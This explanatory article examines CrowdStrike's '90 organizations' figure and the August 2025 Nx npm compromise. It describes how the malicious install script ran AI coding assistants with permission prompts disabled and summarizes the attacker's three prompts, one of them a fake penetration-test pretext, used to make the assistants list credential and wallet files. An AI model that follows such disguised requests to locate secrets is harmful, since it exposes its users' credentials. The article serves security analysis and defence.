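# Malicious prompts to AI tools at more than 90 organizations: CrowdStrike's 2026 finding and the evidence behind it

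## Background: AI coding assistants, software packages and the CrowdStrike report

The American security company CrowdStrike (2026) announced on 24 February that adversaries had "exploited legitimate GenAI tools at more than 90 organizations", using malicious prompts to generate commands for stealing credentials and cryptocurrency. Generative AI (GenAI) is software that produces text, code or images in response to a prompt, an instruction in ordinary language. The announcement accompanied CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026). In the body of the report, the company traces the figure to a single event, the Nx attack. In August 2025, an unidentified attacker published malicious versions of Nx, a tool for building software. The organizations counted are CrowdStrike customers whose systems ran the malicious code.

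The attack exploited AI assistants that could execute commands and installers that ran strangers' code without asking the user for approval, both of which many programmers had on their computers in 2025.

### CrowdStrike and its annual report

CrowdStrike, founded in 2011, sells security software by subscription. Its main product, Falcon, uses a small program called a sensor, which runs on each of a customer's computers. The sensor sends CrowdStrike a record of activity on the computer, such as which programs start and which accounts log in. CrowdStrike says in its *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual filing that US law requires of listed companies, that it receives trillions of these events per week.

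The Global Threat Report draws on that stream and on the work of CrowdStrike's staff. Staff in a service named OverWatch search customers' data for intruders. Others investigate break-ins after they happen, work the industry calls incident response. An intelligence team follows the attackers, partly by reading the forums where they talk. By the end of 2025 it was tracking 281 named groups, 24 of them new that year.

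This gives CrowdStrike first-hand evidence of what ran on its customers' machines, which few outsiders have. It has much less evidence about machines without its sensor, so its counts would not normally include a hobbyist's laptop or a small firm that uses another supplier. Outsiders also cannot inspect the underlying records, which belong to private customers.

CrowdStrike also sells defences against the threats it describes. The last pages of the Global Threat Report list its products, including Falcon AI Detection and Response, which monitors the prompts that employees and AI systems send and receive. CrowdStrike (2026) told investors that subscriptions of all kinds brought in $1.40 billion in the three months to 31 July 2026. The company gains if buyers believe that "Prompts are the New Malware", the slogan under which its February announcement presented the 90 organizations.

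The interest is more evident in the announcement's wording than in the analysis behind it. CrowdStrike's analysts wrote that AI so far mostly improves established techniques and has not created new kinds of attack. They also judged LAMEHUG, a Russian spying program that gets its commands from a language model, to be no meaningful advance on ordinary malware. Palmer (2026) reported both judgements on the day of release in *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly, Warns CrowdStrike*, though the headline was about the 89% rise CrowdStrike had found in attacks by adversaries who use AI.

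### Assistants that run commands

The simplest chatbots only return text. If an answer contains a command, the user has to copy it, decide whether it looks sensible, and run it. The model cannot read a file on the user's computer unless the user uploads it.

An AI command-line assistant takes over the copying and running. It works in a terminal, the text window where programmers type commands, and connects a language model to functions that act on the machine. According to Google's *Tools reference* for Gemini CLI, the model can list a folder's contents, search inside files for a pattern, read and write files, search the web, and execute arbitrary shell commands, meaning any instruction the user could type to the operating system. Anthropic's Claude Code and the command-line version of Amazon Q work in much the same way.

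Suppose a developer asks a coding assistant why a login test fails. The model requests a function, in this case the command that runs the test. The assistant runs the command on the developer's machine and sends the output back to the model, which is usually on its provider's servers. The model may then request the file mentioned in the error message. This cycle repeats until the model proposes a fix.

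AI coding assistants also run with the developer's own access. In its guide to Amazon Q's assistant, Kiro Community notes that the tool has no permissions of its own and uses whatever credentials the user has configured on the machine. It therefore advises people who use the assistant on Amazon's cloud to give it read-only credentials. The assistant can generally open any file the developer can. At the operating-system level, a command from the assistant looks much like one the developer typed. That makes misuse hard to spot, because the assistant also searches folders and reads configuration files in normal use.

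The main safeguard in 2025 was the permission prompt. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's prompt shows the exact command with a short description, such as "Run the test suite", and the user can approve it once, approve it and similar commands from then on, or refuse. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, from March 2026, describes the default in that period, when every file write and shell command needed approval. Google likewise requires confirmation before Gemini CLI changes a file or runs a shell command.

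Reading is freer than writing in all three tools. Claude Code's current version runs a fixed set of read-only commands without a prompt, among them the standard ones for listing folders, displaying files and searching text. Gemini CLI asks for confirmation mainly when a function would change something. Kiro's *Managing tool permissions*, which covers the successor to Amazon Q's assistant, describes reading within the current folder as trusted by default. This is sensible when the user wrote the request, since an assistant that stopped at every file would be useless for exploring a large body of code. For someone hunting for passwords, though, reading files is most of the job. (These documents describe 2026 versions, and the details may have differed at the time of the Nx attack.)

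Each of the three tools also has a setting that turns off the approval prompts. In Claude Code, a user can add "dangerously-skip-permissions" to the command that starts the program; in Amazon Q's assistant, the equivalent is "trust-all-tools". The settings exist so that developers can leave a long task running without approving each step. Anthropic advises using its version only in isolated environments where the assistant can do no damage, and Kiro now displays a warning that the user must acknowledge. However, another program running under the developer's account can also start the assistant with the approval prompts turned off.

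How well permission prompts protect users depends largely on whether people read them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, in real use, users approved 97% of permission prompts, and that as of June 2026 a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts bypassed. The high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness, because most of the commands were presumably harmless and approving them was correct. Anthropic therefore also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work, and partway through each session the text of one prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. They may have been careless because they were working in a test environment and had nothing at stake, and Anthropic was arguing for a replacement for manual approval. Still, the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in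 a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, as one would expect if people stop reading them.

The replacement is auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews the assistant's actions and blocks any it classes as dangerous. Anthropic began making it the default on 14 August 2026, and its *Permission modes* now lists it as the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan. The other two assistants have also changed since the Nx attack. Google moved individual users from Gemini CLI to a new product in June 2026, as Google's *An important update transitioning Gemini CLI to Antigravity CLI* (2026) explains, but organizations with paid licences kept access. Amazon Q's assistant has become Kiro CLI, though Kiro's *Migrating from Q* says the older program remains available without new features.

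### npm packages and install scripts

Programmers who work in JavaScript, the main language of websites, write only part of the code they use and download the rest as packages from npm, a public registry. A package usually needs other packages, called dependencies, which can have dependencies of their own. A single command, "npm install", downloads them all, which can mean hundreds of packages by people the developer has never heard of. Nx is one of the packages on npm.

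Some packages contain install scripts, which run when the package is installed. npm's *scripts*, from the documentation for the previous version, describes three of them (preinstall, install and postinstall) and notes that a script can be any kind of executable file, not just JavaScript. Install scripts have a narrow legitimate use, which is to compile parts of a package for the receiving computer's type of processor. npm's maintainers tell package authors that they should almost never need to write a preinstall or install script themselves.

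For years npm nevertheless ran these scripts automatically for every dependency in the tree. In June 2026, GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) announced that this would end. Version 12 was released the following month and runs dependencies' scripts only if the developer has explicitly allowed them, according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). The Nx attack came almost a year earlier, in August 2025, when typing "npm install" could be enough to run whatever code the latest publisher of any package in the tree had put there, with the same access to files as the person typing.

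A developer who installs Nx trusts the people who maintain it, but the registry identifies publishers by their accounts and tokens. An attacker who gains the ability to publish under a trusted name can release a new version, and everyone who installs or updates the package while that version is available receives the attacker's code. Often nobody is present when this happens, because companies have build servers that automatically compile and test their software and fetch packages each time.

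Security specialists call this a supply chain attack because the attacker reaches the victims through a supplier. CrowdStrike's analysts consider it one of the defining tactics of 2025. In November of that year, attackers compromised 690 npm packages to distribute ShaiHulud, a program that steals credentials and spreads on its own.

### What a developer's machine holds

Developers make good targets because their computers hold many credentials for other systems. A token is a string of characters that gives its holder access to an account or service without a password. A token for GitHub, where many companies store their code, may open private projects, and one for npm may allow its holder to publish packages. SSH keys are files that let the holder log in to remote servers. Cloud keys give control over servers and storage that a company rents from a provider such as Amazon. Configuration files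 often contain database passwords in plain text. Wallet files hold the secret keys to cryptocurrency, and a victim generally cannot reverse a thief's transfer.

Many of these secrets are stored on disk in readable form because programs have to use them without anyone there to type a password. For the same reason, they often lack the second check that protects an ordinary login, such as a code sent to a phone. npm offered tokens that bypass two-factor authentication, and GitHub did not begin withdrawing their most sensitive uses until the July 2026 release.

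A thief with a working credential does not have to break in, because the login looks like an employee's. CrowdStrike found no malware in 82% of its detections in 2025, up from 51% in 2020, and attributed 35% of the cloud incidents it saw to the abuse of valid accounts. A thief with a developer's publishing token can also reach people well outside the developer's employer, by putting malicious code into a package and collecting credentials from those who install it. In February 2025 a North Korean group used malicious software delivered through a compromised supplier to steal $1.46 billion in cryptocurrency, the largest single theft ever reported.

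Developers store credentials in different places, which makes them slower to steal. A conventional credential-stealing program searches a list of locations chosen in advance and misses credentials kept elsewhere. A language model can search from a description of what to look for. The attacker behind the malicious Nx packages wrote code to delegate that search to the AI assistants already on the victims' machines.

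## What the report says and how the 90 organizations were counted

CrowdStrike's figure of 90 organizations came from a single attack on one software tool, Nx. The company made the claim in at least five documents in 2026, but only the full Global Threat Report mentions Nx. The press release, blog post, web page and executive summary give no indication that the figure came from one attack.

### Five documents, one number

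In the press release, CrowdStrike wrote that adversaries had exploited AI tools "by injecting malicious prompts to generate commands for stealing credentials and cryptocurrency". CrowdStrike (2026) used almost the same sentence in a blog post that day and in its *2026 Global Threat Report Executive Summary* (2026), where it appears under the words "AI has become a target". On the report's web page, CrowdStrike (2026) shortened the claim to "90+ organizations had legitimate AI tools exploited" and described what was stolen as "sensitive data". George Kurtz, CrowdStrike's chief executive, left the number out of his foreword to the full report, but wrote that adversaries had used malicious prompts to make legitimate AI tools generate "unauthorized commands".

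CrowdStrike explains the figure on page 17 of the full report, where it describes the Nx attack and attributes it to one unidentified attacker. The malicious packages contained code designed to make AI command-line tools on victims' own machines, such as Claude and Gemini, generate commands for stealing credentials and cryptocurrency. CrowdStrike says that OverWatch and CrowdStrike Services, its incident response arm, "responded to more than 90 customers whose systems were running" this code.

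These customers are almost certainly the press release's 90 organizations, although CrowdStrike does not say so outright. The number, the method and what was stolen all match, and no other case in the body of the report fits.

| Statement | Who acted | What they did | Number | Nx named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike's press release | "Adversaries" | Exploited AI tools by injecting malicious prompts | More than 90 organizations | No |
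| CrowdStrike's web page | Nobody specified | Exploited AI tools to generate commands and steal data | 90+ organizations | No |
| Kurtz's foreword | "Adversaries" | Exploited AI tools by injecting malicious prompts | None | No |
| Page 17 of CrowdStrike's report | One unidentified actor | Published code designed to use AI tools | More than 90 customers running the code | Yes |

The plural "adversaries" is partly press-release convention, but it misleads here because the next sentence of the release begins with "They" and describes fake AI servers and attacks on AI development platforms. In the report, these are separate incidents, and CrowdStrike does not link them to whoever attacked Nx. A reader of the release could easily think that several groups had broken into AI tools at many companies.

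The press release makes a bigger change by replacing "designed to use", which describes what the attacker intended, with "exploited", which implies that it worked. For the press release to be literally true of an organization, the malicious code had to run there on a machine that had one of the AI assistants, and the assistant had to accept the prompt and produce commands that served the theft. The figure on page 17 covers organizations where the code ran. The analysts open the passage by writing that attackers "have used AI tools on their victims' systems", so they evidently believed that the technique had worked somewhere, but they did not write that it had worked at 90 organizations.

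The blog post and the executive summary also put "In 2025" in front of the claim, so it reads like a total for the year. The malicious packages were available for just over five hours, according to Kurmi (2025), who analysed them for the security company StepSecurity the day after their release. The number therefore reflects how widely developers used Nx and how quickly they installed new versions. It is poor evidence of how often attackers in general used their victims' AI tools in 2025, and it gives no basis for expecting another 90 organizations in 2026. There could be far more victims that year or hardly any, depending on whether another popular package is attacked.

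### Attack surface or attacker's tool

CrowdStrike's press release covered the 90 organizations under the heading "AI Is the New Attack Surface", together with the attacks on AI development platforms and the fake AI servers. An organization's attack surface is the set of points where an attacker could try to get in or do damage.

The analysts arranged the same material differently, dividing their chapter on AI into a part about attackers who use AI and a part about threats to AI systems. The development platforms and the fake servers are in the part about threats to AI systems, as the press release would suggest. The Nx attack is in the part about attackers who use AI, among cases such as ransomware gangs running AI-written scripts.

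The analysts' arrangement fits the facts better. The attacker got in through npm, and page 17 describes no flaw in Claude or Gemini. A company without AI assistants would still have run the malicious code if its developers installed the packages. It could also have lost credentials, since Kurmi found that the code stole SSH keys and npm tokens as well as using AI tools. Companies that never installed the packages were not at risk from this attacker, however many AI assistants they used.

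The press release's heading is still partly justified. The assistants gave the attacker a ready-made search tool, which the attacker would not have had at a company that had removed them. In this sense, an assistant can be part of the attack surface even if it has no defect.

The choice of heading affects what a worried organization does next. Someone who reads the claim as evidence about AI's attack surface may start by monitoring prompts, while someone who reads it as a supply chain attack will probably start with how the company installs packages. CrowdStrike had begun selling its prompt-monitoring product ten weeks before the release, and the launch announcement called the layer where people and programs interact with AI models "a new attack surface" (CrowdStrike, 2025). This commercial interest does not make the heading wrong, but it is a reason to give more weight to the analysts' version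 where the two differ.

The phrase "injecting malicious prompts" causes a similar difficulty because it suggests prompt injection. CrowdStrike's analysts define prompt injection broadly, as crafting inputs that influence a model's behaviour in unintended ways, and the Nx attack might qualify under that definition. It does not qualify under the narrower definition, in which the attacker hides instructions in material that the AI reads for its user, because the malicious code started the assistant and gave it the prompt directly, as a user would.

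The analysts discuss prompt injection three pages later, without mentioning Nx. They say attackers have "begun experimenting" with it, and their example is a phishing email with hidden text meant to confuse an AI-based filter. They add that such techniques have not yet worked consistently at scale. That remark is mainly about attacks on security tools, but it would be an odd one if they thought prompt injection had recently succeeded at more than 90 organizations.

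The analysts are just as restrained about AI in general, which they say mostly improves established techniques. In their view, AI-written scripts make attackers more capable without fundamentally changing how they operate, and attackers usually need technical skill of their own to notice a model's mistakes. The analysts also report evidence that some attackers have run operations with AI agents that need little human oversight, though not at scale. On the report's web page, however, CrowdStrike says adversaries "revolutionized their attacks" by integrating AI.

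The Nx attack is one of the better arguments for the web page's view because its code searched for credentials and cryptocurrency in a new way. Kurmi called it the first documented case of malware that used AI command-line tools for reconnaissance and data theft. But attackers had used poisoned packages and stolen credentials and cryptocurrency before.

### What the count of customers covers

The count is good evidence for what it measures. Whether a known piece of malicious code ran is one of the simplest things CrowdStrike can check in its sensors' records. Once researchers had identified the malicious versions of Nx, CrowdStrike could look for them in every customer's records. It did not have to rely on a survey, or on victims noticing the theft and admitting to it, which companies are often reluctant to do. The word "responded" also implies that staff acted on each case, so the figure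 is probably not a raw tally of automatic alerts.

"More than 90" is a plausible figure for a popular developer tool, even allowing for CrowdStrike's commercial interest. Kurmi estimated that thousands of developers may have been exposed. It is reasonable to accept that the attacker's code ran at 90 or more organizations and to treat that as a minimum for the whole attack.

CrowdStrike devotes only one sentence to these customers and does not say how many had an AI assistant on the affected machines. According to the report, the code was designed to use Claude and Gemini, but some of the machines, such as build servers, might well have had neither installed.

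Nor does CrowdStrike report what the assistants did. An assistant could refuse the request, fail to run because nobody had logged in to it, or carry out the search in full. Going by the published text alone, the number of these customers whose assistant actually helped the attacker could be anything from a handful to all of them. (Data that leaked during the attack gives a better idea of how often assistants complied, but it does not identify CrowdStrike's customers.)

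The losses are also unknown. Malicious code can run without completing its work, and CrowdStrike's software or staff may have stopped it at some customers before any data left. Other customers may have lost everything on a developer's machine. "Responded to" could cover both outcomes, and the response could have been anything from a phone warning to an investigation lasting weeks. Where credentials were stolen, the conventional part of the code may have taken them without any help from AI.

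CrowdStrike does not name the customers or give their countries, industries or sizes. It counts customers rather than computers, so a start-up with one infected laptop and a bank with 200 infected machines would each count once.

The count also excludes organizations that were not CrowdStrike customers, so the true total must be higher unless every affected organization was a customer. The press release obscures this limit by changing "customers" to "organizations", which makes "more than 90" sound like an estimate of all the victims. Scaling up from CrowdStrike's market share cannot establish the true total, because organizations that pay for a well-known security service may differ from other Nx users in how many developers they employ and how they install software.

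### The 89% rise in attacks

The most prominent AI statistic in the report is an 89% rise, from 2024 to 2025, in attacks by what CrowdStrike calls AI-enabled adversaries. This figure covers many groups and is separate from the count of 90 organizations, which are customers affected by one attack. The unidentified Nx attacker may not be among those groups.

CrowdStrike discloses little about how it calculated the 89%. The report does not give the number of attacks in either year, list all the groups it classed as AI-enabled, or explain how much AI use qualifies a group. It is also unclear whether both years' totals cover the same groups. If CrowdStrike classed more groups as AI-enabled in 2025 than in 2024, part of the rise could come from reclassification.

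One chart shows incidents rising by 109%, 134%, 16% and 88% for four AI-using groups, without giving the underlying numbers. The 134% apparently belongs to PUNK SPIDER, the criminals behind the Akira ransomware. CrowdStrike's chapter on ransomware reports 198 intrusions by the group in 2025, up 134%, which implies about 85 the year before. The chart therefore seems to include all of PUNK SPIDER's intrusions, whether or not they involved AI. The 109% also suggests this, since it apparently belongs to FAMOUS CHOLLIMA, a North Korean group whose overall activity doubled, according to CrowdStrike.

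If CrowdStrike calculated the 89% in the same way, it measures the increase in all attacks by groups that use AI, whether or not each attack involved AI. Every attack by RENAISSANCE SPIDER, another group in the chart, would count towards the total, even though the only use of AI that the report describes for this group is translating its lures into Ukrainian.

This figure is weak evidence that AI caused the increase. CrowdStrike reports that most of the attackers who adopted AI carried out more attacks than in 2024, and AI may well have helped them. But analysts have many more chances to catch a group using an AI-written script if it has 198 intrusions than if it has five, so busy groups are more likely to be classed as AI-enabled. The report does not include a growth rate for groups that do not use AI, which would help to separate these explanations.

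CrowdStrike also changed the wording in the subtitle of its press release, from attacks by AI-enabled adversaries to "AI-enabled attacks", which suggests that AI was involved in each attack.

In a television interview broadcast on 2 December 2026, Kurtz said almost half of the attacks CrowdStrike had tracked in the previous month were AI-assisted (Thoelcke, 2026, *Almost Half of the Cyberattacks CrowdStrike Tracks Are Now AI-Assisted*). This more recent figure appears to count attacks that themselves involved AI, so it would be more informative than the 89% if CrowdStrike published a definition of "AI-assisted" and the numbers behind it. A share of one month's attacks cannot confirm or contradict a growth rate for 2025.

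### Press coverage and later statements

Journalists who repeated the claim about 90 organizations tended to stray further from the account on page 17 of the report. ITPro's *CrowdStrike says AI is officially supercharging cyber attacks* reproduced the press release's sentence almost word for word and followed it with a section headed "Prompt injection attacks gain traction". The example in that section, the phishing email with hidden text, was unrelated to the 90 organizations. ITPro also reported that the use of AI among state-sponsored hackers had risen by 89%. The press release made this mistake easy to make, since it gives the 89% figure under a heading about the use of AI by nation states and criminals.

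Dille wrote in MeriTalk, a news site on US government technology, that adversaries had "exploited more than 90 organizations" by manipulating generative AI tools. That sounds like 90 successful break-ins, but according to the press release, the attackers had exploited tools at those organizations. Neither article mentions Nx.

Cyber Daily quoted the sentence from Kurtz's foreword and took it to mean that attackers were bypassing the safeguards of legitimate AI tools to use them. That reading fits a criminal who tricks a chatbot into writing malware, which does happen, but the Nx attacker used the victims' own AI assistants. The misreading is understandable because the foreword gives no example that would have corrected it. Palmer did not mention the 90 organizations but, much like the press release's subtitle, turned the 89% into a near doubling of "AI-enabled cyber-attacks".

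CrowdStrike does not appear to have explained the number since. The notes to its podcast episode about the report, CrowdStrike's *Speed, Stealth, and AI* (2026), mention the 89% but not the 90 organizations. In August 2026, CrowdStrike (2026) announced its next threat report with new examples of attacks on AI software, including a North Korean group's insertion of a malicious npm package into 131 AI framework packages. The announcement did not repeat or clarify the earlier figure. The web page for the February report still included the line about "90+ organizations" while the company was streaming its Fal.Con 2026 conference.

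## What the malicious code did with the AI assistants

The malicious versions of Nx used AI assistants only to list files that were likely to contain passwords, keys or cryptocurrency wallets. An ordinary script in the same package started the assistants, read the files they listed, took the victim's GitHub and npm tokens, and uploaded the results. These details are much better established than anything about the 90 organizations, because the attacker left the code readable and several security companies published analyses of it the next day.

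### How the attacker got Nx's publishing token

To publish under Nx's name, the attacker needed a token for the project's npm packages. Nx's maintainers stored one on GitHub, where only the automated job that releases new versions was supposed to read it. GitHub calls such jobs workflows, and they run on a server when something happens in a repository, the online folder that holds a project's code.

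On 21 August 2025, the Nx team added a workflow that checked the titles of pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code. Anyone with a GitHub account can submit one to a public project like Nx. The workflow inserted each title into a command and ran it, so any command in the title ran too. OSV's *MAL-2025-41436* (2025), an entry in a public database of malicious and vulnerable software, includes the full advisory in which Nx's maintainers explained the flaw. They had not seen how it could expose secrets, because the workflow had no access to the npm token.

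In *S1ngularity*, the Nx company's account of the attack, Strumpflohner describes the settings that let attackers use the flaw to reach the token. The workflow ran with the permissions of Nx's repository even when a stranger had submitted the pull request. The repository also still had an old GitHub default that let workflows change its contents as well as read them. GitHub made read-only access the default in February 2023, but only for new repositories. Because the team had allowed the publishing workflow to be started by hand, a program with the right permissions could start it too.

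On 24 August, the attacker submitted a pull request with commands in its title. The commands created a branch, a parallel copy of the code, in which a malicious script replaced one of Nx's own, and then started the publishing workflow on that branch. The workflow had access to the npm token, so the script was able to read the token and sent it to an outside web address. The attacker deleted the branch and the records of the run, but Nx later reconstructed the sequence of events from GitHub's audit logs.

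By then, the Nx team thought it had fixed the problem. The security researcher Adnan Khan had pointed out the flaw on X about six hours after the workflow was added, and the team removed the workflow from the main branch the following afternoon. The team then turned on a scanning tool, which found no critical vulnerabilities. However, older branches still contained the workflow, and GitHub ran the copy in whichever branch a pull request targeted. The maintainers discovered this only on 27 August, when they reproduced the attack.

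Gooding (2025) argues in *Nx Investigation Reveals GitHub Actions Workflow Exploit Led to npm Token Theft* that Khan's post put useful pressure on the team but also gave attackers a head start. The dates are consistent with this, but nobody has shown that the attacker saw the post.

*Weaponizing AI Coding Agents for Malware in the Nx Malicious Package* (2025), by the security company Snyk, estimates that Claude Code generated the flawed workflow behind the attack. Snyk gives no evidence for this, and Nx's maintainers do not mention it in their advisory. Programmers were making this kind of mistake long before they had AI assistants, so it matters little whether Claude Code wrote the workflow.

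Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* (2025) attributes the attack to phishing aimed at npm maintainers and dates it to mid-September. Both claims conflict with Nx's logs. Attackers phished maintainers of other npm packages that summer, including those of ESLint and Prettier in July, so Okta may have confused the incidents.

### The timeline of 26 and 27 August

With the token, the attacker could publish to npm without going through Nx's release process. Nx's maintainers had to use two-factor authentication to log in, but not to publish with a token. Recent genuine versions of Nx came with provenance, a signed record of where a package was built. The malicious versions had none, which later helped the team work out that they had not come from its systems. The lack of provenance did not protect users, because npm also installs packages without it.

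The attacker published 19 malicious versions of eight packages in just over two hours, according to the npm timestamps in *Analysing the AI used in the Nx Attack* (McCarty, 2025). Eight of the 19 were versions of the main Nx package, and the rest were of supporting packages.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 August, 22:31 to 22:46 | The attacker publishes 13 malicious versions across all eight packages |
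| 26 August, 23:54 | The attacker publishes two more versions of the main package, with a new prompt |
| 27 August, 00:16 to 00:37 | The attacker publishes the last four versions |
| 27 August, 00:30 | A user reports the problem on Nx's GitHub page |
| 27 August, 01:58 | A member of the Nx team notices the report |
| 27 August, 02:44 | npm removes the main package's malicious versions and most of the others |
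| 27 August, 03:52 | Nx revokes the compromised account's access |
| 27 August, 09:05 | GitHub starts hiding the repositories that hold stolen data |
| 27 August, 10:20 | npm removes the last two malicious packages |

Published accounts differ on how long the packages were available. Strumpflohner gives four hours, while Kurmi (2025), in *s1ngularity*, and Snyk give five hours and 20 minutes. The shorter period ends when npm removed the malicious versions of the main package, and the longer one ends over an hour later, when Nx revoked the account's access. Most users would want to know when they could have installed a malicious version of Nx, so four hours is the better figure for them.

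Neither figure covers two supporting packages, @nx/key and @nx/enterprise-cloud, whose malicious versions stayed on npm for nearly 12 hours. These packages presumably have far fewer users than Nx itself. Some companies also install packages from an internal copy of the registry, where a malicious version could remain after npm deleted it. Nx's maintainers asked the people who run these copies to remove the affected versions.

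Estimates of Nx's weekly downloads range from 4 million (Kurmi) to about 6 million (Strumpflohner). If downloads were spread evenly, there would be 100,000 to 150,000 in four hours and 12 minutes. The number of malicious downloads must have been much lower, since many projects specify an exact version and do not pick up a new one automatically.

### Installation through a code editor

Some victims never chose to install Nx but had Nx Console, an extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code. At start-up, the extension downloaded the latest version of Nx just to check its version number, and this also ran the package's install script. Opening the editor between 22:37 and 02:44 could therefore be enough to run the malicious code, and some of the people who reported it had no projects that used Nx.

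The advisory in OSV lists versions 18.6.30 to 18.65.1 of the extension as affected. A developer's comment that Kurmi quotes starts the range at 18.63, so the advisory's lower number may be a typing error. Nx released a version without the check at 12:33 on 27 August. (This was separate from an incident in May 2026, when a malicious version of the extension itself was available for 39 minutes, according to Nx.)

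Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026) describes a break-in that began when an employee opened an editor that had the extension. CrowdStrike does not report how its customers came to run the code, but some may have run it the same way. A company that searched only its own projects for Nx would have missed machines exposed through the extension.

### What the script did, in order

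Google named the malicious program QUIETVAULT. It ran as an install script immediately after npm installed the package. Kurmi published one version in full, so readers can follow its steps in order.

On Windows, the script stopped at once and did no harm, so a computer could have run the malicious code without losing anything. CrowdStrike does not break down its count by operating system.

On Macs and Linux machines, the script first copied the environment variables, settings that the operating system passes to programs and that often include passwords and keys. It then looked for Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Amazon Q's assistant. It ran every one it found with permission prompts turned off, in a mode that handles a single request, so the assistant could work without anyone at the keyboard.

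In the version that Kurmi published, each assistant had 200 seconds to finish. Gooding, Brown and van der Zee (2025), in *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools*, found other versions with a limit of 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes. The script waited for each assistant and moved on to the next step if the assistant refused or ran out of time.

The malicious code then got the user's GitHub token from GitHub's command-line program, which supplies it to anyone working in that user's account, and read the npm token from npm's settings file. The attacker had put these steps after the AI assistant's search, which was slow and unreliable, so a developer who lost patience and cancelled the installation during the search might have kept both tokens.

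The script then sabotaged the computer by adding a shutdown command to the files that run whenever the user opens a terminal. Gooding and colleagues wrote that every new terminal would shut the computer down immediately, but Nx's maintainers explained that the command normally asks for the user's password first. The motive is unclear. Snyk suggested that the attacker may have wanted to hide the theft, but a password prompt followed by a shutdown is more likely to draw attention to it.

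The script then read every file the assistants had listed and added the contents to what it had already collected. It also added any text the assistants had printed, including refusals and error messages, which let researchers later study how often the assistants complied.

Finally, the script used the stolen GitHub token to create a public repository in the victim's account, with a name beginning "s1ngularity-repository", and uploaded everything there as a single file. It encoded the data three times in base64, a standard format that needs no key to decode, so anyone who found the repository could read the stolen credentials. The repositories stayed easy to find until GitHub began hiding them, more than ten hours after the first malicious release.

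According to *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, an analysis by the cloud security company Wiz, the attacker probably chose this method to avoid renting a server that investigators could trace. However, the script could not upload anything from a machine where it found no GitHub token. The list of files and the sabotage still remained on those machines.

### Finding files and stealing them

The script took the most immediately useful credentials without any help from AI.

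| Material | How the script obtained it | Did it need an assistant? |
|---|---|---|
| Environment variables | Copied them from the running system | No |
| GitHub token | Asked GitHub's command-line program | No |
| npm token | Read npm's settings file | No |
| SSH keys | Read files on an assistant's list | Yes |
| Cryptocurrency wallets | Read files on an assistant's list | Yes |
| Other configuration files | Read files on an assistant's list | Yes |

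The script that Kurmi published has no separate step for stealing SSH keys (see the row for SSH keys), although Kurmi's summary lists them among the things the malware stole. The script would have uploaded an SSH key only if an AI assistant had put it on the list. At a company without AI assistants, it would not have taken SSH keys or wallet files unless their contents were also in an environment variable.

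CrowdStrike's analysts wrote that the malicious packages used AI tools "to generate commands to steal authentication materials and cryptocurrency assets". This is partly right. In the prompts, the attacker asked for a list of files, not commands, but an assistant generally has to write commands to search for them. When McCarty ran the attacker's first prompt on a test Mac, Gemini wrote a search command, part of which did not work on macOS, and then corrected it.

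These commands, however, only found files and recorded their locations. Code the attacker had written in advance then stole the files. The phrase describes the attacker's purpose accurately but is misleading about the assistant's role. It would be more precise to write that the code used AI assistants to find files for it to steal. The mention of cryptocurrency also describes only what the attacker was after, since Wiz had found no successful theft of it in the leaked data.

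CrowdStrike's wording fits the Russian program LAMEHUG much better. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), which calls it PROMPTSTEAL, reports that the program prompts a language model to write commands that gather system information and copy documents into a folder. The program then runs the commands without checking them and sends the results to the attacker's server. By contrast, Google's analysts describe QUIETVAULT's AI search as an addition to its theft of GitHub and npm tokens.

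The published script went straight to the places where GitHub's and npm's own programs keep their tokens, which did not require a language model. An AI assistant could have listed a file that happened to contain such a token. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), from Google's incident response company, does not make this distinction when it credits the AI prompts with helping to "locate and steal" GitHub and npm tokens.

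It is unclear why the attacker used AI for the search at all. The first prompt named the folders to search, limited how deep to go and listed the words to look for in file names. A competent programmer could have written the same search in a few lines of ordinary code, which would have worked on every machine without the risk of a refusal. Okta credits the assistants with working out the best places to look, but this prompt had already specified them.

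Wiz suggests that using the assistants made the attack more flexible and perhaps harder to detect, but less reliable. Security software that looks for suspicious code might well overlook a search described in plain English. The later prompts made better use of the model by leaving more to its judgement. The assistants still gave the attacker no new access, because the script already had the user's access to files.

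### The three prompts

The attacker changed the prompt twice in about two hours. In each version, the attacker described the task differently but requested the same result, a list of file locations saved where the script could find it.

The attacker released the first prompt at 22:31. It requested cryptocurrency wallets and keys, and listed several wallet programs and the usual file names for private keys and stored passwords. It included no cover story. Gooding and colleagues noted that it made no attempt to get around a model's safety restrictions, and a model could easily have recognized what the files were for. But the request was precise, so an assistant that followed it would return files worth stealing.

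At 23:54 the attacker tried a new prompt, with the pretext that the assistant was carrying out an authorized penetration test, a simulated attack that an organization commissions to find its own weaknesses. The prompt no longer mentioned wallets. It asked for a wide range of text files that might be interesting and told the assistant not to open, copy or send them.

That restriction didn't hinder the attacker, because the script was going to read and upload the files itself. McCarty thinks the attacker added it to avoid setting off security software on the victim's machine. It may also have been meant to make the model, which received only the request for a list, less likely to refuse. Even if an assistant followed the instructions exactly and read nothing confidential, the script could use its list to find the files to take.

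In the last prompt, the attackers no longer mentioned security testing. They described the assistant as a file-search agent and asked it for configuration files, much as a developer might when exploring an unfamiliar project. In the final version, which appeared at 00:37, they excluded source code, emphasised files that contain settings and asked the assistant to finish in a reasonable time. These changes would have shortened the search and left out some of the irrelevant files that the penetration-test prompt was likely to turn up, such as licences and introductory notes.

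McCarty counts four prompts because the neutral one came in two forms, while Wiz counts three. McCarty found the earlier neutral form in version 21.7.0, released at 00:17, but Wiz assigns that version to the penetration-test prompt. Wiz also places the original wallet prompt in a version released one minute earlier, which would mean the attacker briefly went back to it. The disagreement is minor, since the two analyses agree on what the prompts asked for and roughly on their order.

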